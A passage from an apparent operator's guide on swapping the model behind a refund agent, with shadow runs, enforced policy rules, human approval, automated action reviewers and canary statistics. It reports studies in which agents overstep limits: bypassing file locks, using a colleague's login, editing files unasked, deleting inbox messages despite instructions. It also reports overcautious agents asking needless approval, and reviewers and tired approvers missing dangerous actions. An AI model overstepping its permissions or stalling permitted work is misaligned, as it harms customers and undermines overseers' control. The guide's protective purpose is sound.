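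Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, used 100 real, public coding sessions instead of invented tasks. They cut each session off partway through and had a language model play the user and the tools for up to three more exchanges. Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro each continued all 100 sessions in three scenarios, for a total of 900 audits.

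In one scenario, the user only asks questions, such as why a program is slow, and the agent might start changing files. In another, the agent's own login fails, but it could use a colleague's. In the last, the agent needs to edit a locked file.

On a scale from 1 to 10, the average overeagerness scores were 1.53 for Kimi, 1.50 for DeepSeek and 1.38 for Terra. Scores varied more by scenario than by model. Each model's average differed by 0.47 to 0.67 points between its highest and lowest scenarios, while the models differed by at most 0.43 points within any one scenario. About seven in ten audits received the lowest possible score, which limits how much the averages can differ.

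Counting specific behaviours gives a different picture:

| Scenario | Audits with the behaviour, per 100, across the three models |
|---|---|
| Uses a colleague's login | 1 to 6 |
| Changes files when the user only asks questions | 6 to 31 |
| Gets around the lock on a file | 87 to 94 |

Kimi changed files in 31 of the 100 question-only audits, DeepSeek in 15 and Terra in 6. The equivalent for a refund agent would be cancelling a customer's order when she had only asked whether she could return a kettle. A different model had the highest count in each of the three scenarios, but the gaps in the other two scenarios are small enough to be chance.

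The count of 31 also depends heavily on whether tiny actions are included. A person rechecked ten of the question-only audits blind and disagreed with the automated judge on three. In all three, the agent had edited only comments or documentation, which the judge's rules counted but the person considered immaterial. After weighting the sample to represent all 300 audits, the researchers estimated that a person would confirm about 55% of the judge's positive verdicts, though ten audits are too few for a firm estimate.

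Models that behave alike without a written rule can behave differently when given one. In the locked-file scenario, an agent might reasonably take the lock for a fault, so Lim and Neo repeated the test with a project instruction that prohibited changing read-only files. Terra and DeepSeek stopped getting around the lock altogether, while Kimi still did so in 13 of 100 audits. Moonshot, which makes Kimi, has itself reported "excessive proactiveness" in the model. A team whose rules are all explicit should therefore test the candidate with those rules in place.

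### When more action is better

These studies count only overreach, so they can't show whether acting more often helps the user. Pei and colleagues examined both overreach and helpful action. They built 400 everyday scenarios in which an assistant watches a person's email, calendar, chats and wallet and decides whether to help without being asked. The assistant can look through files and databases before deciding. Twenty annotators judged 8,000 responses from ten models, and they accepted inaction when holding back was right.

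The annotators rejected 3,575 responses, 61.2% of them for acting too early or doing too much. Qwen3.8-27B always stepped in when it should have, but it stepped in almost every time, and the annotators accepted only 55.1% of its responses.

The researchers also compared two pairs of models at moments that both models in the pair had faced. They describe the second pair as a move from Gemini 3.8 Flash to Gemini 3.1 Pro, which raises interventions and lowers acceptability. Judging by the version numbers, 3.1 Pro is the older model, so the table reverses that comparison to match the direction of an upgrade:

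| Change of model | Shared moments | Intervention rate | Acceptable responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B to Qwen3.8-27B | 201 | +27.4 points | +14.4 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash | 623 | −28.9 points | +14.8 points |

Both model changes improved the results, though the first greatly increased intervention and the second greatly reduced it. The smaller Qwen model had often done too little. With the larger one, failures to help enough fell by 17.9 points, while premature or excessive interventions rose by 6.0. Gemini 3.1 Pro had often intervened too much. With 3.8 Flash, acceptable interventions fell by 5.9 points, but acceptable restraint rose by 20.7.

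Pei and colleagues caution that these comparisons do not isolate the effect of intervening more. The larger Qwen model differs from the smaller one in both version and size, and the Gemini models come from different product lines. The models may also have looked up different information before deciding.

Counting only the messages sent can miss an important difference between two models, which is how much each message includes. In one scenario, the stored permission allowed a message containing only the words "kitchen sneakers". Qwen3.8-27B sent exactly that, and the annotator accepted it. Claude Opus 5.5 had read the same restriction but added a name, a place and a request for Saturday morning, which the annotator judged excessive.

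### Why the studies seem to disagree

At face value, Overeager-Bench attributes eagerness to the harness, the continuation audits attribute it to the situation, and HALO attributes it to the model. Much of this disagreement comes from what each study varied. Lim and Neo gave all three models the same minimal harness prompt, so their results can't show how much a harness matters. HALO offered every model the same set of apps, and its ten models ranged from small open-weight systems to leading commercial ones, which made large differences between models more likely.

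Averages can hide differences in how readily models act. The overall scores in the continuation audits combine three behaviours with very different frequencies, which conceals a 25-percentage-point gap between Kimi and Terra in the question-only scenario. An average across the harnesses in Overeager-Bench would similarly hide that replacing GLM with Sonnet raised the overeager rate in one harness and lowered it in another. These results are compatible with a model's eagerness depending on the harness and the kind of case.

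None of the studies used a customer-service agent, and two deliberately used situations that tempt an agent to overreach. Their percentages are therefore a poor guide to how an agent will handle refund requests. The studies do support measuring how readily the new model acts in the operator's own harness, on the operator's own cases, and separately for each kind of action.

### Reasoning effort and the number of actions

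Many models let the operator choose how much they reason before answering. This setting, usually called reasoning effort, also changes how many actions an agent takes. Badertdinov and Golubev compared settings on 110 programming tasks while keeping the model and harness the same. Raising GPT-5.5's effort from medium to "xhigh" increased its average tool calls per task from 24.2 to 43.4. Claude Opus 4.8's average rose from 31.3 at low effort to 54.4 at xhigh.

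More than half of Opus's additional calls went to exploring and reading code. The agent reviewed its changes after the last edit in 66.8% of runs at xhigh effort, compared with 12.7% at low effort. Total calls rose by three-quarters, but the share that changed files fell from 19.9% to 15.4%, so the number of changes probably rose by about a third. This is a reason to count look-ups and changes separately. It gives no evidence that more reasoning makes an agent overreach, because the study did not check whether any of these actions exceeded the request.

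The number of tool calls also varies between generations, with no steady trend. At medium effort, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 each made about 24 calls per task, and GPT-5.6 Sol made 12.8. At high effort, the average fell from 47.2 with Claude Opus 4.6 to 33.2 with Opus 4.8, then rose to 47.6 with Opus 5. Newer models sometimes combine several steps in one command, so a lower count does not necessarily mean the agent did less.

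Holding reasoning effort constant would help isolate the effect of a new model, but it is hard to do. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* warns that effort levels with the same name do not produce the same amount of thinking in different models, and recommends testing all the levels again. GPT-6 Astra has no "none" setting, so an agent that used "none" with its old model has to move to "low" when it switches. The shop should therefore compare the complete setups it would run, and test a second effort level if the action rate changes unexpectedly.

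### What model providers say about readiness to act

In 2025, OpenAI advised developers on "agentic eagerness" in its *GPT-5 prompting guide*. One sample prompt tells the model to continue until it has solved the problem and not to ask the user to confirm its assumptions. OpenAI also recommended defining which actions are safe and when the model may hand a task back. For GPT-5.5, it advised developers of coding agents to state when the agent should continue and when it should ask for help.

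A newer model can also be more hesitant. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, GPT-6 Astra is more likely to ask for clarification where earlier models would have made an assumption, so it may stop when the user expected it to carry on. OpenAI offers prompts that encourage the model to act, and its migration advice covers agents that keep asking for unnecessary approval. A shop that moved to Astra might find fewer premature refunds but more missed actions, and it could easily overlook the missed actions if it tested only for overreach.

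Anthropic describes both increases and decreases in how readily its models act. It warned that Claude Fable 5 sometimes takes actions nobody requested, such as drafting an email. Its successor, Fable 5.1, may ask permission for work the user already requested, and may also fix nearby code the user never mentioned. A single eagerness score could average these two faults into an apparently normal result. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* lists approvals and "caution that builds up" among the differences in Fable 5.2, and initiative and scope among those in Sonnet 5.5.

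An unchanged prompt can make a new model act too readily. Anthropic says that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 respond more strongly to the operator's standing instructions than earlier models did. Emphatic wording that got a reluctant older model to use a tool may make a newer model use it too often. If the shop had written "you MUST resolve the request" because its old model escalated too often, the candidate might follow that sentence much more literally.

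Correcting one fault can cause another. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic suggests telling the model that the user is not watching and cannot answer questions, so that it finishes its work without asking. The company warns that this may also make the model less likely to ask about ambiguous requests. Staff would often want a refund agent to ask in those cases.

These descriptions come from the companies that sell the models, mostly concern coding, and rarely include rates. They are best treated as predictions for the operator to test. OpenAI presents its prompts as starting points for developers to evaluate on their own work.

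If the shop changes the prompt and the model together, it can't tell from one comparison which change altered the action rate. It can run the candidate on the same 1,000 cases with the old prompt and then with the revised one. Suppose the current model acts in 60% of cases with the old prompt, while the candidate acts in 72% with the old prompt and 63% with the revised one. The model change then accounts for a rise of 12 points and the prompt change for a fall of 9. The revised prompt may have suppressed good actions as well as bad ones, so the shop has to compare the candidate's actions under both prompts with the staff's decisions. It should then confirm the result on new cases, because a prompt adjusted to suit these 1,000 may work less well on others.

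## Tightening the policy before the new model may act

In the shadow run, the candidate acted in 28.9% of the cases where staff would have held, compared with 10.5% for the incumbent. The shop could reject the candidate for that reason, or keep it and narrow what it may do without a person's approval.

### Rules outside the model and instructions to it

| Lever | What the shop might set | What applies it |
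|---|---|---|
| Approval threshold | Hold refunds above $30 instead of $50 | Policy software |
| Rule by type of action | Hold every refusal | Policy software |
| Required step | Allow a refusal only after asking for a photograph | Policy software |
| Cap | One refund per case, $500 of refunds an hour | Policy software |
| Removed tool | No tool for cancelling orders | Harness |
| Prompt wording | "Ask if evidence is missing" | The model |
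| Reasoning effort | Medium instead of high | The model |

Policy software works the same way whichever model proposes the action. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) describes one such service, with an example in which AWS turns a plain-language sentence into a formal rule that lets a refund agent pay only refunds under $500.

Rules can also depend on what has already happened in a case. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* gives examples from banking, such as allowing a transfer only to an account the agent looked up within the past hour. The shop could require the order number in a refund to match an order the agent has just looked up. Other examples limit the number of transfers, cap their total value, impose a waiting period or make each approval valid for one transfer only. These limits apply only within one session, so they would reset if a customer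 opened a second chat. An hourly cap for the whole shop needs a counter in the payment system.

Instructions are easier to write, but their effect depends on the model. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes an agent that began deleting messages from a safety researcher's inbox after she had told it to confirm before acting. An instruction that works can stop working at the next upgrade. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, Fable 5.1 usually followed a prompt line asking it to answer without deliberating, but Fable 5.2 deliberated anyway at medium effort and above.

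Instructions are still useful for what a fixed rule can't express. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* suggests telling the model to check that the evidence supports a specific action before it changes anything, and to pause before destructive or irreversible steps. It also suggests lowering the effort level if a task takes longer than necessary. The shop can use such instructions to reduce bad proposals, but it needs an enforced rule for any action where a mistake would be unacceptable.

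### Choosing a rule from the dry run

The shop can test rules on the 720 actions the candidate proposed in the shadow run. For each rule, it counts how many actions the rule would have held and how many of those were premature. The figures below leave out the existing $50 limit for simplicity. The percentages are shares of the 380 cases in which staff held.

| New rule | Actions held | Premature | Also taken by staff | Actions executed | Premature actions executed |
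|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 720 | 110 (28.9%) |
| Hold refusals if the customer has sent no photograph or receipt | 130 | 80 | 50 | 590 | 30 (7.9%) |
| Hold all refusals | 200 | 90 | 110 | 520 | 20 (5.3%) |

Under the rule about missing evidence, the candidate executes 590 actions, compared with the incumbent's 600. For each model, staff would also have acted in 560 of those cases, so premature actions fall from 40 to 30. The shop therefore gets fewer wrong actions from the upgrade, but no more automation.

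It may even create more work for staff. The incumbent escalated 150 of the 1,000 cases. The candidate escalates 130 and leaves another 130 waiting for approval, so staff would handle about 2,600 cases a week instead of 1,500. The shop could reduce this work by having the harness return each refusal to the candidate with an instruction to ask for a photograph first. Customers would then wait longer, including in the 50 cases that staff would have settled at once.

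Whether a wider rule is worthwhile depends on the costs. With the earlier figures of $20 for a premature action and $6 for a needless hold, holding a group of actions pays off if:

share that is premature > 6 ÷ (6 + 20) ≈ 23%

Of the 130 refusals without evidence, 62% were premature, so holding them is clearly worthwhile. Of the other 70 refusals, only 10 (14%) were premature, so the drawbacks of holding those too would outweigh the benefits. The calculation assumes that staff stop every premature action and leaves out the time they spend doing so.

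The penalty assigned to each kind of error can determine which policy scores best. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, tested an automated guard on 125 coding actions, most of them chosen to be difficult. The penalty for missing an action that the guard should have blocked was 50 times that for a needless escalation, and the policy with the lowest total penalty was to escalate almost everything. Turan notes that a less extreme ratio would give a different answer. A shop should therefore check whether its preferred rule still wins when a premature action costs $10 or $40.

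### Why the rule needs fresh cases

Like a revised prompt, a rule chosen on these 1,000 requests may work less well on others, so the 7.9% is probably too low, especially if the shop tried many rules. Even without this problem, the 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from about 5.6% to 11%, which includes the incumbent's 10.5%. The shop should settle the wording of the rule and then apply it to a new random sample of requests that staff have decided blind. If the rate in that sample is 12%, the new model no longer appears safer than the incumbent.

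*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the ride-hailing company Uber that checks whether messages to and from an agent fall within the agent's job. The developers divide examples into one pool for finding improvements and others for testing them. They keep near-duplicates and related conversations in the same pool because otherwise a rule could pass the test on cases almost identical to those it was based on.

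They also tested three successive versions of the system's list of permitted requests and replies, each on a part of their benchmark that they had not used to write that version. Accuracy rose from 91.9% to 96.1% and then to 96.7%. In the last step, wrongly approved messages fell from 5.1% to 2.7%, but wrongly blocked ones rose from 2.7% to 3.9%. Each part contained only about 670 messages, so both changes could be due to chance. The first revision produced most of the gain, and a shop that keeps adjusting its rules may also gain little after the first round.

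### Testing and versioning the model and policy as a pair

A rule that suits one model may not suit another. The rule about missing evidence is useful here because the candidate refuses too readily. If a model usually asked for a photograph first, the same rule might hold mostly sound refusals. Keeping the old policy with the candidate would bring the premature-action rate back to 28.9%. The harness has stored both models' proposals, so the shop can compare all four combinations of model and policy without another shadow run.

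The shop should then give a single version number to the chosen combination of model, prompt, effort level, tools and policy. Otherwise, part of it can change unnoticed. Anthropic warns that Claude Opus 5.5 uses medium effort by default, while Fable 5.2 uses high. If the shop has never set the effort level itself, its requests will still succeed after the switch, but costs, speed and results may change.

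Parts of a version also need to change together. With Fable 5.2, a request can fail if the operator changes the prompt or the list of tools during a conversation and then sends back the model's earlier reasoning. A shop that removes a tool should therefore use the new version only for new cases and let open cases finish on the old one. The shop can still block the tool at once through the policy software, because that doesn't change the conversation.

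### Running a policy in shadow

A new policy can block legitimate work, so it needs its own trial. At Uber, developers revise a copy of the policy rather than the one in use. They test the copy on clear-cut cases, on attacks and difficult cases, and on recent real traffic. After a person reviews it, the new policy runs in shadow on a sample of live traffic. If it does well, it takes effect on a limited scale and then fully. The same frozen copy goes through all these stages, and if something goes wrong, the old policy stays in force or is restored.

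Pal and colleagues emphasise that the disagreement rate between the old and new policies is not an error rate. If the new policy would hold 130 refusals that the old one allows, the shop can't tell from that number how many were wrong. As in the shadow run, people have to judge the disagreements and a sample of the agreements. The production system reportedly blocks fewer than 1% of legitimate messages and lets through fewer than 2% of those it should block. However, it checks only the user's messages and the agent's final reply, not the tool calls in between, so it could not have stopped a wrong refund. The shop can copy the release process but has to apply it to proposed actions.

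The shop can also shadow one rule at a time. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* describes a setting that evaluates a rule on every live request and records whether the rule would have changed the decision, without enforcing it. AWS treats a sustained count of zero changes as a sign that enforcing the rule won't block current traffic, but if the rule is meant to restrain a candidate that acts too readily, a count of zero would mean that the rule has no effect.

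While the incumbent handles the live work, a shadowed policy is applied only to the incumbent's actions. To test the policy for the candidate, the team must also run the candidate's proposed actions through it.

### When approvers stop reading

An approval rule protects customers only if the approvers reject bad proposals. For the candidate to cause no more premature actions than the incumbent, they would have to stop at least 70 of the 80 premature refusals that the rule holds for approval.

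People can do far worse. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which 1,053 paid testers worked through coding sessions where one permission request had been replaced with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of them rejected it, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. If the shop's staff stopped only 13.6% of the premature refusals, 99 premature actions would go through instead of 30.

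Staff would probably do better than that. The testers were not working on their own code, and they saw one bad request among many harmless ones, whereas more than half of the shop's held refusals are wrong. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result because it was promoting an automated alternative. In its usage data, Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual permission requests, which suggests that the kind of request matters.

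Letting people set the rules doesn't solve the problem. Yan had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated assistant that sometimes went beyond its task. One group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, and picked "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. In that group, the assistant executed 148 actions outside its task, and participants had approved 133 of them when asked. Yan recruited some of this group later, without random assignment, and the simulation took only minutes, so the comparison with other groups is uncertain. But "ask" clearly only postpones a decision. If a refund above the price paid is never right, the policy should block it instead of asking someone.

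Requiring more approvals can even make an agent less safe. Turan simulated a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for the first 50 requests and then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further one, down to a minimum of 20%. When the guard escalated all 125 actions, 39% of the dangerous ones got through. When it escalated 72% of the actions, 22% of the dangerous ones got through. This follows from the assumed fatigue, and Turan did not test real reviewers, but it illustrates how routine approvals can make review less reliable even when each takes only seconds.

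*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and links 31 of them to approval requests that showed a command but not its effect. The shop's approvers should therefore see the customer's message, the evidence and the amount of money at stake, not just a tool call. They could also choose the outcome themselves. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes an AWS option that lets a person change the details of a proposed action before it runs, which requires more thought than clicking "approve".

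The policy can hold more actions than staff can review. If it holds 1,300 a week and staff can review 1,000, the backlog grows by 300 a week. Customers then wait longer for the refunds and answers that the candidate got right, and managers may press staff to approve faster.

### Models that review actions

A second model can review proposed actions before they run. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, uses a small model for this. Gomes and McPeak explain in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that fixed rules and an isolated workspace already cover most actions, so the reviewer judges only the rest. It compares each action with what the user asked for, and it can read files before deciding, because a command such as `python script.py` may be harmless or destructive depending on the script. When it blocks an action, it sends the agent an explanation, and the agent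 can often find a safer way without interrupting the user.

Cursor tested the reviewer on 6,122 labelled examples from about 12 hours of its own developers' work, and added invented examples of rare, serious failures. The developers had to redo labels whenever they changed the categories in the policy. They also ran cases repeatedly, and treated a split such as six approvals and four blocks as a sign that the instructions were unclear. The reviewer now blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and about 7% of chats have at least one interruption. These figures measure how little the reviewer disturbs users, but not how many harmful actions it lets through.

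Other companies have published estimates of that:

| Reviewer | Harmless or routine actions | Overeager actions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Auto-review | Approved 99.1% of real requests to leave the isolated workspace | Missed 9.7% of invented cases |
| Anthropic's auto mode | Blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions | Missed 17% of 52 real cases |

OpenAI's figures come from *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026), and Anthropic's come from *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The 17% is more relevant to an operator because it concerns real actions, but it is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations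 from the reviewer's input so that they can't sway the reviewer towards approval.

If a reviewer missed 17% of the shop's 80 premature refusals, the candidate would still take about 44 premature actions, slightly more than the incumbent. The rate for refunds could be quite different, so the shop would need to test the reviewer on its own blind decisions. The operator will eventually replace the reviewer model too, so its version should be recorded with the agent's. Both companies warn against treating such a reviewer as a guarantee, and Anthropic says it does not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

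### When to loosen the rules again

When rules are too strict, people find ways around them. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizeable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with `python`, which lets the agent run almost anything. The shop's staff might likewise start approving refused actions in bulk. The operator can more safely relax a rule deliberately, for a narrow group of cases, than leave staff to work around it.

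A high approval rate is weak evidence for doing so. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) concluded from interviews with software practitioners that repeated approvals may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving rather than growing trust. The shop can get better evidence by having staff decide a random sample of the held cases without seeing the candidate's proposal. It can also add a few proposals it knows are wrong to the queue, much as Anthropic did with its testers, to check whether approvers are still reading. Nobody should execute these test proposals, even if an approver accepts them.

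Suppose the shop has blind decisions on 60 held refusals of requests made long after the return deadline, and 5 of the refusals were premature. That is 8%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4% to 18%. The whole interval is below the 23% at which holding refusals becomes worthwhile, so the shop could let the candidate refuse these requests by itself. It should still hold refusals for expensive orders, because a wrong refusal there costs more than the average used to calculate the 23%.

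OpenAI gives similar advice for Codex, saying that if too many routine actions need review, the operator should add narrow exceptions based on past records instead of training the reviewer to approve more. AWS's log-only setting also helps, because the shop can stop enforcing a rule and still count the actions the rule would have held. If those actions start to produce complaints, the shop can enforce the rule again. Each relaxation creates a new combination of model and policy, which needs its own version number and a check on fresh cases.

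## Letting the new model act on a small share of cases

Under the rule that holds refusals without a photograph or receipt, the candidate would execute 590 actions per 1,000 requests. The shop runs a canary to learn how customers will respond to those actions. At 2%, the candidate receives 200 of the week's 10,000 requests and executes about 118 actions, of which 104 are refunds and 14 are refusals.

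### Assigning customers to a version

The harness should choose a model when a case opens and keep it until the case closes. A refund case can last for days, and if the harness picked a model at random for each message, the candidate might ask for a photograph on Monday and the incumbent might receive it on Thursday. Nobody could then tell which model caused a later complaint. Assigning each customer to one model is better still, because otherwise a customer refused by one model could open a second case and try the other.

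To assign customers to a version, the harness can combine each customer's account number with the name of the canary and compute a number from 0 to 99 that looks random but comes out the same every time. Customers with a 0 or a 1 get the candidate. Giving the next canary a new name selects a different 2%, so the same people don't receive every untested model. For a coding agent, the natural unit to assign is a whole repository, since two versions editing the same files would make conflicting changes.

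In *From traces to experiments*, Virani, Goetz-Weiss and Silva recommend using a feature flag for this "sticky" assignment. They also suggest tracking what happens after the agent replies, such as whether the ticket reopens. They work for Datadog, a monitoring company that sells both the flags and the software for comparing results. InfoQ's *Datadog Brings Production Experimentation to AI Agent Observability* (2026) reports that the company's agent monitoring now includes experiments that compare versions on production traffic. AWS offers weighted routing, which sends a chosen percentage of traffic to each version. The shop has to check that whichever tool it uses splits traffic by customer.

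AWS distinguishes staged rollouts, which limit how many people a fault can reach, from A/B tests, which use the same routing to measure which version performs better. A share of cases small enough to contain a fault is often too small to compare the versions. Suppose 2% of the incumbent's cases lead to a complaint and 4% of the candidate's do. In 200 cases, the shop would expect eight complaints with the candidate and four with the incumbent. If it stops the canary at eight complaints, it will stop a candidate as good as the incumbent about 5% of the time, but the worse candidate only about 55% of the time. With 1,000 cases, stopping at 28 complaints would stop the worse candidate about 98% of the time with a similar false alarm rate.

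### Limiting what the candidate can do

Besides the share of traffic, Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, lists limits on the tools the candidate may use, the number of tool calls, the data it may read, its running time and its budget. For an agent that changes records, Lonkar suggests that a shadow run or approval of each action may be more appropriate than live execution. The shop can start with approval, because at 17 actions a day one person can approve everything for the first few days.

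After that, the candidate should start with actions the shop can undo. Staff can cancel a refund if the harness waits an hour before paying it, but they may never recover the money once it reaches the customer's card. The shop can reverse a refusal by paying later, but in practice only customers who complain will get that correction. The shop might therefore begin with delayed refunds of up to $20, then add larger refunds and finally refusals, reaching the full 118 actions a week only at that last step.

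Caps limit the damage even if every test has missed a fault. With a cap of 25 refunds a day and the policy's existing $50 limit per refund, the candidate can pay out at most $1,250 a day without approval. It should normally make about 15 refunds a day, so it will rarely reach the cap.

The shop also has to freeze the candidate. Lonkar points out that if an agent changes itself during a canary, the team is no longer monitoring the version that passed the earlier checks. Freezing covers the model, prompt, effort level, tools, policy and memory. The shop therefore can't call the model through an alias, which could switch to a different version. If the harness saves lessons from each case and feeds them into later prompts, the agent that acts in the third week follows different instructions from the one staff checked in the first. The shop can turn this memory off for the canary or treat each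 change to it as a new version.

Someone needs explicit authority to stop the canary. The support manager on duty should be able to do so without first convincing the engineers who want to release the model. The shop should write the limits down before it starts, for example:

| What the shop counts | Limit | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds to the wrong person or on the wrong order | 1 | The harness stops the canary |
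| Premature actions that staff find | 12 in a week | The manager stops the canary and the team reviews the cases |
| Refunds paid | 25 in a day | The harness holds further refunds for approval |
| Complaints | The limits of a sequential test, explained below | The manager stops the canary or lets it grow |

The limit of 12 premature actions comes from the dry run, where 30 of the 590 actions were premature. At that rate, the canary should have about six a week, and 12 or more would occur by chance in about one week in 50. A limit of one premature action would stop almost any candidate in its first few days.

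### When both models work on the same records

Comparing the two groups is fair only if the candidate's work doesn't affect the incumbent's cases. But both models share the shop's records, staff and budget. Suppose a husband and wife write separately about the same cracked kettle, and one case goes to the candidate and the other to the incumbent. Each model looks up the order, finds no refund on it and proposes to pay $40. The payment system has to enforce one refund per item, because neither model has access to the other's proposed refund.

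Shared notes can distort the results without causing any visible error. If the candidate writes in the product notes that this kettle usually cracks through misuse, the incumbent may read the note and refuse more refund requests too. Refusals then rise in both groups and the difference between them shrinks, which makes the candidate look less harsh than it is. The harness can label each note with the version that wrote it and hide the candidate's general notes from the incumbent until the canary ends. The candidate also needs its own refund cap, because with a single cap for the whole shop, a surge of refunds from the candidate could leave the incumbent's customers waiting for approval.

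Some effects are too small to notice in a canary but become serious at full scale. A full rollout would give staff 1,100 extra cases a week, but a 2% canary adds only 22, so nobody waits noticeably longer. The shop can use the canary to measure what share of cases the candidate passes to staff, but it has to calculate how a full rollout would affect waiting times.

The shop can detect some interference by checking whether the incumbent's results changed when the canary began. A change could also have another cause, such as the start of the Christmas season, so it suggests interference but doesn't prove it.

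### How much a week without harm proves

Suppose the shop counts a refund to the wrong person or on the wrong order as a serious error, and staff find none among the first week's 118 actions. If every action has an independent chance p of being a serious error, the chance of seeing none in n actions is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which a clean result would occur only 5% of the time:

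(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

For 118 actions, the bound is about 2.5%. The clean week is therefore compatible with one serious error in every 40 actions, or nearly 150 serious errors a week after a full rollout. The approximation is very close for large n. Lonkar found no harmful outcomes in 3,000 simulated trials and gives an exact upper limit of 0.0998%, compared with the approximation's 0.1%.

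| Share of requests | Actions a week | Upper bound after one clean week | Clean weeks needed for a bound of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 59 | 5.1% | 51 |
| 2% | 118 | 2.5% | 25 |
| 5% | 295 | 1.0% | 10 |
| 10% | 590 | 0.5% | 5 |

The real bound is usually weaker. Only 14 of the 118 actions are refusals, so even after a clean week, the exact upper bound on the rate of serious errors among refusals is 19%. Lonkar also warns that treating several cases from one user as independent can understate the uncertainty. If the 118 actions came from 100 customers, the cautious approach is to use 100 as the sample size, which gives an upper bound of 3% on the share of customers who suffer a serious error. The formula is also valid only if someone would have noticed every error. If staff find only half of them, the bound doubles to about 5%. Checking all 118 actions at three minutes each takes about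 six hours, so one advantage of a small canary is that staff can review every action.

A canary needs 3,000 clean actions to reach a bound of 0.1%, whatever its share of traffic, so a larger canary doesn't expose more customers before reaching that bound. A smaller one is still safer because faults take time to discover. If complaints arrive two weeks after the decision, the candidate will have executed another 236 actions by then at a 2% share, or 1,180 at 10%.

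The shop can combine the two by running at 2% for two weeks and then moving to 10%. It would reach 3,000 actions after nearly seven weeks and then wait two more for the last complaints, about 61 days in all. An operator who starts only when Anthropic gives its minimum 60 days' notice of a model's retirement could run out of time even without a replay or shadow run.

A bound of 0.1% may be stricter than the shop needs. A bound of 0.5% requires 600 clean actions. At that rate, the full rollout could produce up to 30 wrong refunds a week, which would cost less than $1,500 with the $50 limit. If an agent can delete a live database, even one deletion in 1,000 actions would be unacceptable, and a canary of realistic size can't rule out rarer deletions. The operator should require approval for such an action or withhold the tool.

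### Checking the results more than once

The 3/n bound assumes that the shop chose the number of actions in advance. Suppose it planned to widen the canary after 3,000 clean actions, but a serious error occurs at action 1,900. The shop then extends the test to 4,740 actions, because one error in that many also gives an upper bound of 0.1%. A candidate whose true error rate is 0.1% now has two ways to pass, and its chance of passing rises from 5% to 7.6%. Restarting the count after every error is much worse, because any candidate that sometimes acts correctly will eventually produce 3,000 clean actions in a row.

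Comparing the two models repeatedly also raises the chance of a false positive. If the models are equally good and the shop runs an ordinary test at the 5% level on all results so far after each of ten equal batches of cases, it has about a 19% chance of finding at least one significant difference. A team that stops as soon as the candidate looks better is likely to promote some candidates because of luck. Virani and colleagues advise continuing until the test meets a stopping rule set beforehand, even when the main measure already looks good.

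The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% among the planned checks, for instance by testing at the 1% level in each of five weeks. Clinical trials use more efficient versions of this idea. Another option is to use confidence sequences, which are confidence intervals that remain valid however often someone looks. If a team monitors a canary repeatedly, Lonkar requires either a method of this kind or a fixed operational limit, such as stopping at the first wrong payment.

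A sequential test can work through the complaints one case at a time. In the version that the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, the shop chooses an acceptable complaint rate, say 2%, and an unacceptable one, say 4%. It keeps a running score that starts at zero:

a case with a complaint adds ln(0.04 ÷ 0.02) ≈ 0.693

a case without one adds ln(0.96 ÷ 0.98) ≈ −0.021

The shop stops the canary if the score reaches 2.89 and passes the candidate if it falls to −2.25. With these limits, the shop would stop a candidate with a 2% complaint rate about 5% of the time and pass one with a 4% rate about 10% of the time. If the test is still running after 200 cases, ten complaints would end the canary, two would let the candidate pass, and three to nine would keep the test going. The test needs about 300 cases on average at either rate, roughly half as many as a fixed-size test with the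 same error rates. The shop should add each case only after the customer has had two weeks to complain, because a case added sooner would count in the candidate's favour even if a complaint came later.

Advice written for busier services can fail at this scale. tianpan.co's *Gating AI Features on Model Performance, Not User Segments* proposes widening a canary from 1% to 5%, 10%, 25%, 50% and 100%, with software that freezes it when quality stays below the old model's for 15 minutes. Comparing against the old model and ignoring brief dips are sensible, but the shop's 2% canary executes one action every 85 minutes on average, so most 15-minute windows would be empty. The post also recommends freezing a canary when task completion falls by five percentage points. With 200 cases a week and a completion rate of 90%, chance alone can move the weekly figure by about four points.

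### A rule for adopting the candidate

The shop uses stop rules to decide when to end a canary, but it also needs to decide whether the candidate is good enough to start one and, later, to replace the incumbent. Lonkar's framework, Evidence-Governed Evolution, makes the decision to start a canary explicit. Lonkar designed it for agents that rewrite their own prompts, memories or tools, and suggests that the same principles can apply to a change of model.

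Let Δ be the candidate's true average score minus that of the version it is up against, with every score between 0 and 1. The candidate may enter the canary if it meets three conditions:

- On at least one main goal, Δ ≥ δ, where δ is the smallest improvement worth having.
- On every protected ability, Δ ≥ −ε, where ε is the largest loss the operator will tolerate.
- It passes every mandatory check.

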